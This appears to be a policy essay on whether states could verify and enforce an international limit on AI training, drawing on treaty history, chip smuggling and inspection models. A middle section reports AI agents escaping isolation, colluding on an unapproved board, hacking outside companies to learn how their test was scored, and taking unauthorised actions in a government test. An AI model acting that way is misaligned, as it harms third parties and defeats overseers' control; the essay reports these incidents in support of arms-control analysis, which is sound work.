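Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They attribute many apparent violations to unclear wording, a lack of capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere required little government capacity, because only governments test nuclear weapons and any government can refrain. A treaty to reduce sulphur dioxide is harder to carry out, because the government has to change the behaviour of power companies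 and millions of drivers. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report how much they used. Most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise.

An AI limit would resemble the sulphur treaty more than the test ban, because private companies do most of the training. But the United States and China have plenty of engineers and officials to enforce it. Weak capacity is a more serious concern in smaller countries that host large data centres for foreign customers.

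Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits. American police tolerate an average speed about ten miles an hour above the limit on main roads, and states likewise tolerate some treaty violations. Chayes and Chayes expect states to tolerate less where security is at stake. If one forbidden training run could decide a contest between states, the parties to an AI agreement could tolerate very little violation.

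The reassuring record of compliance may also mislead, because governments tend to sign treaties that require little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no more in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75%. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

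Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done, and argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishment. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

A limit that stopped the leading developers from building their next models would require a large change from what they would otherwise do. Companies, like governments, could gain more by breaking the limit the more valuable the forbidden system was. Fines that keep factories within a pollution limit might not deter a developer that expected to dominate its industry by breaking the law.

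### What a state owes for what its citizens do

Under international law, a private act counts as a state's own if the state directed it or later adopted it. Otherwise, the state has a duty of due diligence, which means making reasonable efforts to prevent its people from harming other states. It can meet this duty and still fail to prevent the harm.

Under international law, weak domestic law does not excuse a state for failing to stop its own firms and citizens. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that went on to raid Northern merchant ships for the Confederacy. Britain argued that its laws had given it too little power to intervene. In 1872 an international tribunal in Geneva rejected that argument and awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other ships. In 2011, judges of the International Tribunal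 for the Law of the Sea advised that riskier activities require stricter diligence. On that principle, a government would have to take more care over the training of powerful AI than over most industries.

A state can be held responsible for harm even if the victim can't show who ordered it. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because a state controls most of the proof of what happens in its territory.

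An involuntary breach can also become voluntary. When Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as an act of the Iranian state, but it did treat the continuing occupation as one after Iran's leaders endorsed it and kept it going. A government that discovered a forbidden AI system in one of its companies would face a similar choice and might be tempted to keep the system.

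These rules help to assign blame after a breach, but a rival can't use them to tell whether a government is lying. Putnam warned that a negotiator may pass off a deliberate breach as an involuntary one. A government that wanted to cheat could do so through a nominally private company, then claim ignorance when others found out.

The government's behaviour after the discovery offers some evidence of whether it backed the breach. Suppose a rival initially sees a 20% chance that it did, and that 80% of innocent governments would let foreign inspectors question the culprits, but only 10% of guilty ones would. If the government grants access, the chance that it is guilty falls to 3%. If it refuses, the chance rises to 53%. Refusal is still far from proof, because innocent governments also have secrets to protect.

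### The Khan network

Pakistan's handling of A. Q. Khan shows how long such doubts can last. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, where he worked in the early 1970s, and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. The network used workshops and middlemen in countries including Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and South Africa.

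In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts on their way from Malaysia to Libya. Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said that his government had not authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. In 2008 Khan changed his story and said that the Pakistani army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea, but Pakistan denied this.

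Pakistan had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the sales did not breach it. The failures of the supplier countries, several of which had signed the treaty and had no wish to arm Libya, are more worrying for an AI agreement. Their officials missed much of the trade for about 15 years, partly because many of the parts had ordinary industrial uses. In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have and enforce laws against helping private groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but no such obligation covers AI.

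### The return of CFC-11

Under the Montreal Protocol, one government did stop its firms after others pointed out the problem. Factories made insulating foam with CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, and members of the protocol agreed to end its production by 2010. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012; somebody was almost certainly making the gas again.

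That July, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

China inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–17.

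The illegal production had gone on for about five years before anyone reported it, though Chinese officials could have found it sooner. Nobody has shown that Beijing approved of it, and the government had little to gain from cheap foam. The case suggests that a powerful government can overlook illegal factories for years, then close them fairly quickly when it wants to.

An AI agreement would lack two features of this success. CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so scientists in other countries could measure it without China's permission, whereas a secret training run releases nothing comparable. A few years of extra emissions also did limited damage, and the ozone layer could still recover, but states might not be able to reverse the effects of five years of secret AI development.

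### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the time, the American agency responsible for the controls had only one export control officer for South-East Asia, a common route for smuggled chips.

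In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. The scheme had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. Prosecutors said people involved had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. At $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips. Running at 40% of full speed, 5,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations, one of the proposed caps on training, in about two months.

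Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. Huang insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and never knowingly diverted its products. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

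Huang also described how a buyer could obstruct an inspection. Computers with Nvidia's chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months after reaching a data centre. When Nvidia tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, it got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that Nvidia and the Justice Department were still investigating.

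Developers can also use restricted chips without moving them. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips over the internet from data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

This evidence suggests that a government cannot control an industry simply by passing a law. The United States has wanted to keep these chips from China for four years, and the company that designs most of them still cannot say where they all end up. But export controls are harder to enforce than a shared agreement would be. China benefits from the imports and has not promised to stop them, so only one of the two governments is trying to catch the smugglers. Under an agreement that both wanted to keep, Chinese customs officers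 would also be looking for smuggled chips. A register that tracked each chip from the factory would also remove much of the guesswork about who buys chips from the company's customers.

### Breaches that nobody ordered

A firm may lose control of its AI systems, in which case neither the government nor the firm has decided to break the rules. OpenAI's accident of July 2026 came close to this. Its agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which lasted several days. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how their test was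 scored.

Anthropic also reported two incidents in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the model kept treating its environment as a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks.

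The incidents show that two leading companies could not guarantee what their systems would do during a supervised test. A government usually knows less about those systems than the company does, so it could not honestly offer a rival a stronger guarantee. However, the incidents did not breach any treaty, and the agents were not training new models.

An AI agent would need thousands of chips for weeks to carry out a large forbidden training run, and the company would probably notice that it had lost the use of them. A ban on research would be easier to break by accident. Developers already use AI systems to look for better training methods, and an agent with a broad instruction to make some software faster might discover a forbidden one.

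The companies have since tightened their controls. OpenAI's new monitoring tools are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic now blocks most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that developers needed to slow down in a way others could predict and verify. The incidents raise the legal standard for any future accident, because a government can no longer claim that it was unforeseeable.

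### Whether the law binds Americans more tightly

Dodge and Hochberg claim that treaties bind the United States more tightly than China, and they apply this claim to companies as well as governments. They expect American firms to obey an AI treaty "more or less", and they expect the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that nobody in China obeys it.

American courts do not enforce every treaty, however. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners, because the authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August. This was an involuntary breach in Putnam's sense, since the president tried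 to keep the commitment and could not.

Congress can also override a treaty. Chayes and Chayes, who doubt that democracies are more law-abiding than other states, cite a 1972 US court ruling that Congress "can denounce treaties if it sees fit to do so". The case concerned imports from Rhodesia, which Congress had allowed despite UN sanctions.

American officials have also exploited unclear wording. After signing the SALT I agreement of 1972, which banned deliberate concealment, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while modifying them. In the 1980s, the Defense Department tested parts of a missile defence system under its own secret rules for what the ABM Treaty allowed. Chayes and Chayes think the department followed those rules conscientiously, but that the United States would probably not have accepted similar Soviet tests. Downs and colleagues note that the aircraft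 carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, although the Washington Naval Treaty allowed 33,000. The navy justified the difference by citing a clause about protection against air and submarine attack.

American control over exporters has been imperfect too. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries presumably had the will and the means to stop them. Dodge and Hochberg themselves report that Chinese customers could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service after OpenAI barred users in China.

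Still, Dodge and Hochberg have a point about the largest American developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter demanding, in what Dodge and Hochberg call very vague terms, that it treat its newest models as subject to export controls. Anthropic withdrew the models from public release. If one letter could do that, a law implementing a treaty could probably stop the few American companies capable of breaking it, since they have thousands of employees and a great deal to lose in court.

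China could stop its large companies at least as easily. In November 2020 its regulators halted the record share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion. Since 2023, companies have had to register many AI services with the government before offering them to the public. If one of China's leading developers carried out a huge forbidden training run, few foreign governments would believe that Beijing could not have prevented it.

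China has less control over smaller, more scattered businesses, such as the illegal foam factories and Bitcoin miners, who run computers around the clock to earn digital currency. It banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the country's share of global mining fell to zero that July. By September the estimated share was above a fifth again, apparently because miners had been hiding. Miners can spread their machines over many small sites more easily than AI developers can, so the case is better evidence about scattered AI training than about training in a large data centre.

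Dodge and Hochberg are really claiming that China would choose not to control its firms, rather than that it would be unable to. That is ordinary deliberate cheating, so it adds nothing to the fourth premise. The remaining asymmetry is mainly a difference in openness. An American company that broke the limit would have to worry about journalists, lawsuits and its own employees, whereas a Chinese company with official backing would have less to fear from all three.

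China has its own reasons to doubt an American promise. The Senate might refuse to approve a treaty, a court might strike down the rules implementing it, or the next president might abandon it. At the hearing on Nvidia, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the American government had let Huang put national security at risk for years. An official in Beijing could likewise ask whether that government would keep a promise to restrain OpenAI.

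### Criminal groups and states outside the agreement

Some groups would not obey any government that had signed. A drug cartel might see an opportunity if everyone else halted. Ten thousand H100s at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, which the richest cartels could probably afford. Some researchers who had lost their jobs under the agreement might be willing to work for them.

Money and scientists are not always enough for a private group to build the weapon it wants. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with several trained scientists and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. It did make a nerve gas, which it used to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. A criminal AI project would face similar technical difficulties, though stolen models and AI assistants could replace some of the missing expertise.

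States that had not signed would be a more serious problem, because they could build openly and protect their data centres with an army. Companies might also move to these states, much as shipowners register ships in countries with lenient rules.

The usual reply is that outsiders would struggle to get the chips. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that producers made perhaps a hundred times as many of the American-designed chips. As Anthropic's head of national security, he had a commercial interest in stricter controls on China. But if a country with China's money and engineers still depends on foreign chips, a cartel or a small state is very unlikely to make its own. Members of an agreement could refuse to supply countries outside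 it.

Chip scarcity offers less protection against outsiders who already own chips, and smugglers would supply them with more. It also protects less as better methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous system requires. Before taking effect, a limit would therefore have to bring in, or at least cut off, any country with a large stock of chips.

These dangers would exist without an agreement too. Criminals could then buy chips more easily, and every few months the leading companies would produce a better model for them to steal. But a limit would stop the leading developers from advancing, so a much smaller project could eventually overtake them. A cartel with a few thousand smuggled chips would need many years to do so unless methods improved quickly. A state that had kept 100,000 chips would need far less time and would not have broken any promise.

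## How much inspection is enough and what it gives away

Inspectors could close many of the gaps in a limit on AI if they could go anywhere and read anything. The fifth premise of the objection is that states will never allow this, because they would have to spend too much money and give up too much secrecy and sovereignty. Money is probably the smallest problem, since inspectors are cheap compared with an arms race. Secrecy is a harder problem, because an inspector who confirms that a state is complying may also learn how to defeat that state. How much secrecy a state has to give up depends partly on how good the inspection needs to be.

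### Perfect and adequate verification

No treaty offers perfect verification, which would reveal every breach, however small, as Woolf explained in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a report for the US Congress. In the 1970s American officials asked only for adequate verification, meaning high confidence that they would detect a militarily significant breach in time to offset the danger.

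Gottemoeller (2020), in *The New START Verification Regime*, attributes a similar standard to Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator. In her account, monitoring has to reveal cheating early enough for the other side to do something about it before the cheater gains a strategic advantage. In other words,

detection time + response time < breakout time

The Reagan administration considered "adequate" verification too lax, because Soviet breaches could do political harm even if they had no military value. It asked for "effective" verification, which would catch some of those breaches too. Woolf thinks the two standards were much the same in practice. When Nitze defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he promised "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful force unnoticed.

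How much inspection is adequate also depends on how much damage a breach could do. Allan Krass, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, linked the older standard to the belief that small changes in very large arsenals did not matter. That belief may not hold for AI. If one hidden training run could decide a contest between states, inspectors would have to be nearly certain of finding every run of that size, though inspection could still be adequate if it missed a firm that slightly exceeded a cap.

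Detecting a breach in time is useful only if somebody then acts, and better inspection would not fix a failure to respond. Woolf reports that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s opposed treaties because they expected the United States to catch the Soviet Union cheating and do nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge works, still complains that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the arms control process.

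### Why an agreement can fail although both sides want it

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find that fear of cheating only partly explains why states so rarely limit their arms, since a state that wants to prove its honesty can let its rival inspect it. They use a model of two states, A and B, in which B might arm, to explain why states so often refuse inspection.

1. In each period, A either acts against B, for example by attacking or by building up its own forces, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing.
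2. B decides whether to admit inspectors, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If B accepts, it can secretly invest in arms at a cost of k. The investment succeeds with probability λ.
4. If B has invested, A finds out with probability τ, which is higher if B has admitted inspectors.
5. If B succeeds in arming, A has to offer it more from then on.

An agreement saves both sides the cost of arming and fighting. Let S be the total saving, and G what B would gain by arming successfully rather than going back to life without an agreement. Leaving out discounting, A can make compliance worthwhile for B if

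[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that B would lose it by cheating. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. Suppose S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1. If B has a 10% chance of success in each period, A needs at least an 11% chance of detecting the attempt. If B works twice as fast, so that its chance of success is 20%, A needs at least a 31% chance of detection, almost three times as high.

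B also has to be safe from A. B will not let inspectors in if they would learn so much that A would do better by attacking or building up its forces than by keeping the agreement. Suppose A needs a 31% chance of detecting cheating, but any inspection that achieved more than 25% would show A how to defeat B. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both, and they arm, although both would prefer an agreement. If they could redesign the inspections so that B remained safe with a chance of detection as high as 40%, any level between 31% and 40% would be acceptable to both.

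Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspection revealed only whether B was complying, an agreement would be possible even if B could quickly gain a decisive capability and A could respond only slowly. A would see immediately if B started to cheat, and would be no worse off than if B had started pursuing the capability without an agreement. On this view, a cheater's speed can rule out a limit on AI only when inspections also reveal too much.

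This conclusion depends on several assumptions. Coe and Vaynman assume that each period is too short for B to get far before A can react, that inspectors with enough access would certainly detect cheating, and that inspections have negligible running costs. They also assume that inspectors never raise false alarms, though they say a modest rate of false alarms would not change the results much. Only B can arm in the main model, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can.

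The assumption of certain detection is doubtful for AI, because inspectors with access to every known data centre could still miss one they don't know about. The model also assumes that A learns immediately when B succeeds, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. But a state with a secret AI system could use it without telling anyone. In the example above, if success stayed secret unless inspectors caught the attempt, A would need a 20% chance of detection instead of 11%, or 45% instead of 31%.

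### What inspectors learned and what states feared

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed spies in earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the two countries would have avoided war if inspection had not endangered Saddam. That may be too strong, since the United States was already trying to overthrow him and might not have settled for disarmament.

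Between the world wars, Britain was hiding military weaknesses rather than weapons. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might find that some British stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which take years to build and which spies could see from outside the shipyard.

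The negotiators of the INF Treaty found a way to limit what inspections would reveal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive factories. It later proposed permanent inspections at a single missile factory, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

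Besides the number of inspections, states can vary how deep the access goes, whether the parties or a third party do the inspecting, and whether visits are automatic or follow a request (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026). A neutral inspector could in principle see everything and report only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust the inspector not to hide a breach or leak what it saw, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq has made that harder.

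Model weights would be a particularly valuable secret for AI laboratories to protect, because anyone who copied them would have the model. By contrast, a Soviet inspector who saw an American missile did not acquire one. Inspectors might need little access to the weights to check how much compute a laboratory used, but they would need much more to check what its models could do.

### Three inspections or seven

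In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. They could monitor tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water from a distance. Underground tests were harder to monitor, because seismometers could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year. The United States and Britain asked for seven, according to a formerly secret history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968).

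Khrushchev thought more than three inspections amounted to spying, and complained that the American proposals would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party". According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a misunderstanding made matters worse. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed the number with a Soviet minister without an interpreter. Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections, but the Soviet side understood two to four, and Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to accept. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer and refused any inspections. The treaty the three countries signed that August did not cover underground tests.

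Two years later, the American disarmament agency calculated that three inspections would now detect as much as seven would have in 1963, because detection techniques had improved. The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected. They argued that the Soviet Union could conduct useful tests too small for American instruments to identify, and that a few inspections would not help because nobody would know where to send the inspectors. The agency accepted that some tests might escape detection but thought they would be too small to affect the strategic balance. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was also more optimistic than the chiefs.

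Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* follows the test ban negotiations from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration. It finds that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered agreement. For example, experts disagreed about how easily a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The physics was sound, but opponents of a ban assumed that a cheater could find suitable rock, dig the cavity and contain the explosion without being detected. Supporters emphasised how hard all this would be.

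An article with the same title, *The politics of verification* (1993), goes further and accuses American opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in seismic monitoring in order to keep testing. But not every sceptic was dishonest. The Joint Chiefs had a real argument about small tests. Seismologists could estimate the chance of missing an explosion of a given size, but somebody still had to decide whether stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was worth that risk.

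Engineers could estimate the chance of finding a hidden site with 10,000 chips, but the governments negotiating an AI limit would have to decide whether, say, 70% was enough. Opponents could always imagine a smaller or better-hidden site, which supporters could dismiss as insignificant.

### Whether better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that these problems make one another worse. Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs without capping them. A state that fears espionage gives inspectors less data, which makes its rival less sure that the state is complying. The rival's domestic opponents use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive inspection,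 which increases the fear of espionage.

AI could speed up this loop, because a system that can find signs of forbidden training in large sets of records can also find other secrets in them. Reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The cases of Iraq and interwar Britain support Daley's claim that fear of espionage leads states to restrict access. His claim about AI is more speculative, since he gives no example of anyone extracting strategic secrets from compliance records. Still, a cautious government would have to consider what future systems might find in the records it hands over today.

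Restricting access may not always increase doubt. The New START treaty replaced the 12 types of inspection in the original START treaty with two, yet Gottemoeller says that it gave the United States a more accurate count of Russian warheads. START counted each missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, while New START let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles. The effect of a restriction depends on whether the withheld data would have helped to verify compliance with the treaty.

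The 1965 dispute supports Daley's point about domestic opponents, since the Joint Chiefs were no more satisfied after detection improved. But opponents do not always win. The Senate approved New START in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, even though critics said its inspections were too weak. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic politics can also make arms control possible, through leadership changes and social unrest, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

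A state can meet a higher standard of proof without more intrusion if it can gather the evidence from outside. Coe and Vaynman argue that negotiations to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972 largely because satellites had improved in between. Satellites and sales records could help locate large data centres. They could not show what the chips inside were computing, so Daley's loop is a bigger danger for rules about software than for rules about buildings.

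Daley leaves open the possibility of agreement despite the loop. He wants inspection channels that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. He calls this "filterability" and concedes that nobody has shown it would work against a hostile state. He also proposes that experts test supposed ways of cheating before negotiating positions become fixed, so that opponents cannot raise a new technical doubt whenever agreement is near. An international group of seismologists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

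### Putting rival inspectors inside AI companies

Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, think two governments willing to slow down could start without new technology. They propose "whole-lab inspection", under which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question employees, visit data centres, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. AI systems would help them search the records.

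Such inspectors could check compliance with rules that nobody could check from outside. For example, they could see whether a company was letting AI systems design their successors, or whether a later stage of training was meant to improve coding or medical diagnosis. The basic tools exist, since companies already log their experiments, and regulators already place inspectors in banks and nuclear power plants.

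Nobody has tried this kind of inspection between rival states, and the inspectors would depend heavily on the company's own records. A government that wanted to cheat could have the company falsify those records or move the forbidden work elsewhere. Even an honest company may not know everything its systems do, as OpenAI's accident in July showed. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for hidden projects by auditing chip suppliers and checking satellite images and electricity use, but these methods work less well for small sites.

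Their answer to the problem of secrecy is that rivals can already steal most of these secrets. This is the right kind of argument, because in Coe and Vaynman's model only the additional information that inspection reveals can ruin an agreement. If China already knew what American laboratories knew, its inspectors would learn little new.

Inspecting a whole laboratory could give away more than theft does. A thief may get only part of a method, months late, without knowing which experiments failed. An inspector with access to all the code and messages would see the whole method as it developed. The difference would grow if companies improved their security, as they might. The greatest danger is that inspectors could pass what they learned to a covert project at home, which would still need hidden chips but would no longer have to develop its own methods. Whole-lab inspection would therefore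 make covert projects more rewarding, even though it would make cheating harder in known laboratories.

The leading side would lose more by opening its laboratories, so American companies and intelligence agencies would probably object first. Some of their data centres may also serve the military. China might gain more technical knowledge but would have to let foreigners read the internal messages of its most important companies, which could reveal how the Communist Party directs them. Choussat and Khoja expect both governments to become more willing if AI causes a severe enough shock. That is possible, but an agreement that depends on a disaster is not yet ready.

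### Proving compliance without exposing the work

Other researchers want equipment that lets an inspector check one fact without learning anything else. New START is a simple precedent. Inspectors counted the objects on top of a missile while soft covers hid the objects' design. If the host said an object was not a warhead, inspectors used a radiation detector to confirm that it was not nuclear. Each side could examine the other's detectors beforehand. The two sides needed long technical discussions to agree on details such as how soft the covers should be.

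One method for AI would use a small group of chips that both governments had physically secured. A developer would declare a training run and save copies of the model along the way. Inspectors would pick some stretches of the run, and the secured chips would repeat the work from one saved copy to the next. The chips would output only whether the results matched. Power meters would help check that the declared work accounted for everything the data centre's chips had done.

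Baker and colleagues describe this approach and two others, which rely on security features inside the chips and on devices that intercept data passing between chips. Some chips already have the basic security features, but many of the other components do not exist yet, and researchers have not tested the complete systems against a determined state. One of the unsolved problems Baker and colleagues list is that a cheater might design code and data that pass a partial check while hiding forbidden work.

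Cryptographers can also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove some statements without revealing the information behind them. A developer might use one to show that a run stayed below a compute threshold without disclosing its code. Daley points out that such a proof can limit what a particular exchange reveals, under stated assumptions, but cannot stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, though this is still far from a working treaty.

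Governments might also distrust the equipment. China would have reason to suspect security features in chips designed by American companies, and the United States would hesitate to put jointly designed devices next to chips that its intelligence agencies use. Each would want to examine every component, and chip designers might not want to show them. Choussat and Khoja describe a sceptical argument that a slowdown may have to wait years for better equipment, since a state could defeat today's by extracting secret keys or flipping bits with a laser. They reply that better equipment would be welcome but a slowdown does not need it. They would begin with human inspectors and use the time to develop better tools. That order makes sense technically, but governments would have to accept the most revealing kind of inspection first.

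### Outside evaluators as a domestic trial

AI companies could first try embedded inspection in their home countries. In September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators standing access like that of employees, and Anthropic committed to doing so.

Such a trial could give negotiators evidence they lack on questions like how much access an evaluator needs to notice a problem and how long that takes. A company could make the trial more informative by planting a forbidden training run in its records and seeing whether the evaluators find it.

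A domestic trial would avoid the hardest part of Coe and Vaynman's problem. The evaluators would not build competing models or command an army, so a company would have little reason to fear how they might use its secrets. It could also sue them if they broke their contract. A Chinese inspector would answer to a rival government, and no American court could stop that government from using what it had learned. An international agreement would also have to stop a company from withholding evidence of a breach by calling it confidential.

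A more relevant test would be a small exchange of inspectors between the United States and China. Each country's inspectors could watch one declared training run in the other country, at a data centre that did no military work, using equipment both sides had examined. Neither government would learn much about the other's secrets, but each would find out whether the other would let inspectors in at all.

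## How fast a cheater could reach a decisive capability

A limit on AI protects the states that comply with it only if detection time and response time together are shorter than breakout time. The sixth premise of the objection is that a cheater would break out before other states could detect the breach and stop it. Suppose that breakout takes 18 months, that other states need nine months to become sure of the breach, and that their countermeasures take another six months to work. The countermeasures would then work three months before breakout. If better methods cut breakout time to 12 months, and detection and response took as long as before, the countermeasures would work three months after breakout.

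### How nuclear inspectors budget their time

The IAEA plans nuclear inspections around a similar comparison. It starts with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It then estimates the "conversion time" the state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency based its traditional goals for detecting a diversion on these estimates.

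| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the cheater already has the secret factories, has practised with dummy parts and has finished the rest of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has concluded that there are no undeclared materials or activities, presumably because such a state would have to build the factories first.

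Even these goals don't always satisfy the timing condition. A month is too long for plutonium metal, and if detection takes as long as conversion, other governments have no time to respond. Safeguards therefore work partly by deterrence, since a government may decide not to cheat if it expects inspectors to expose it soon afterwards.

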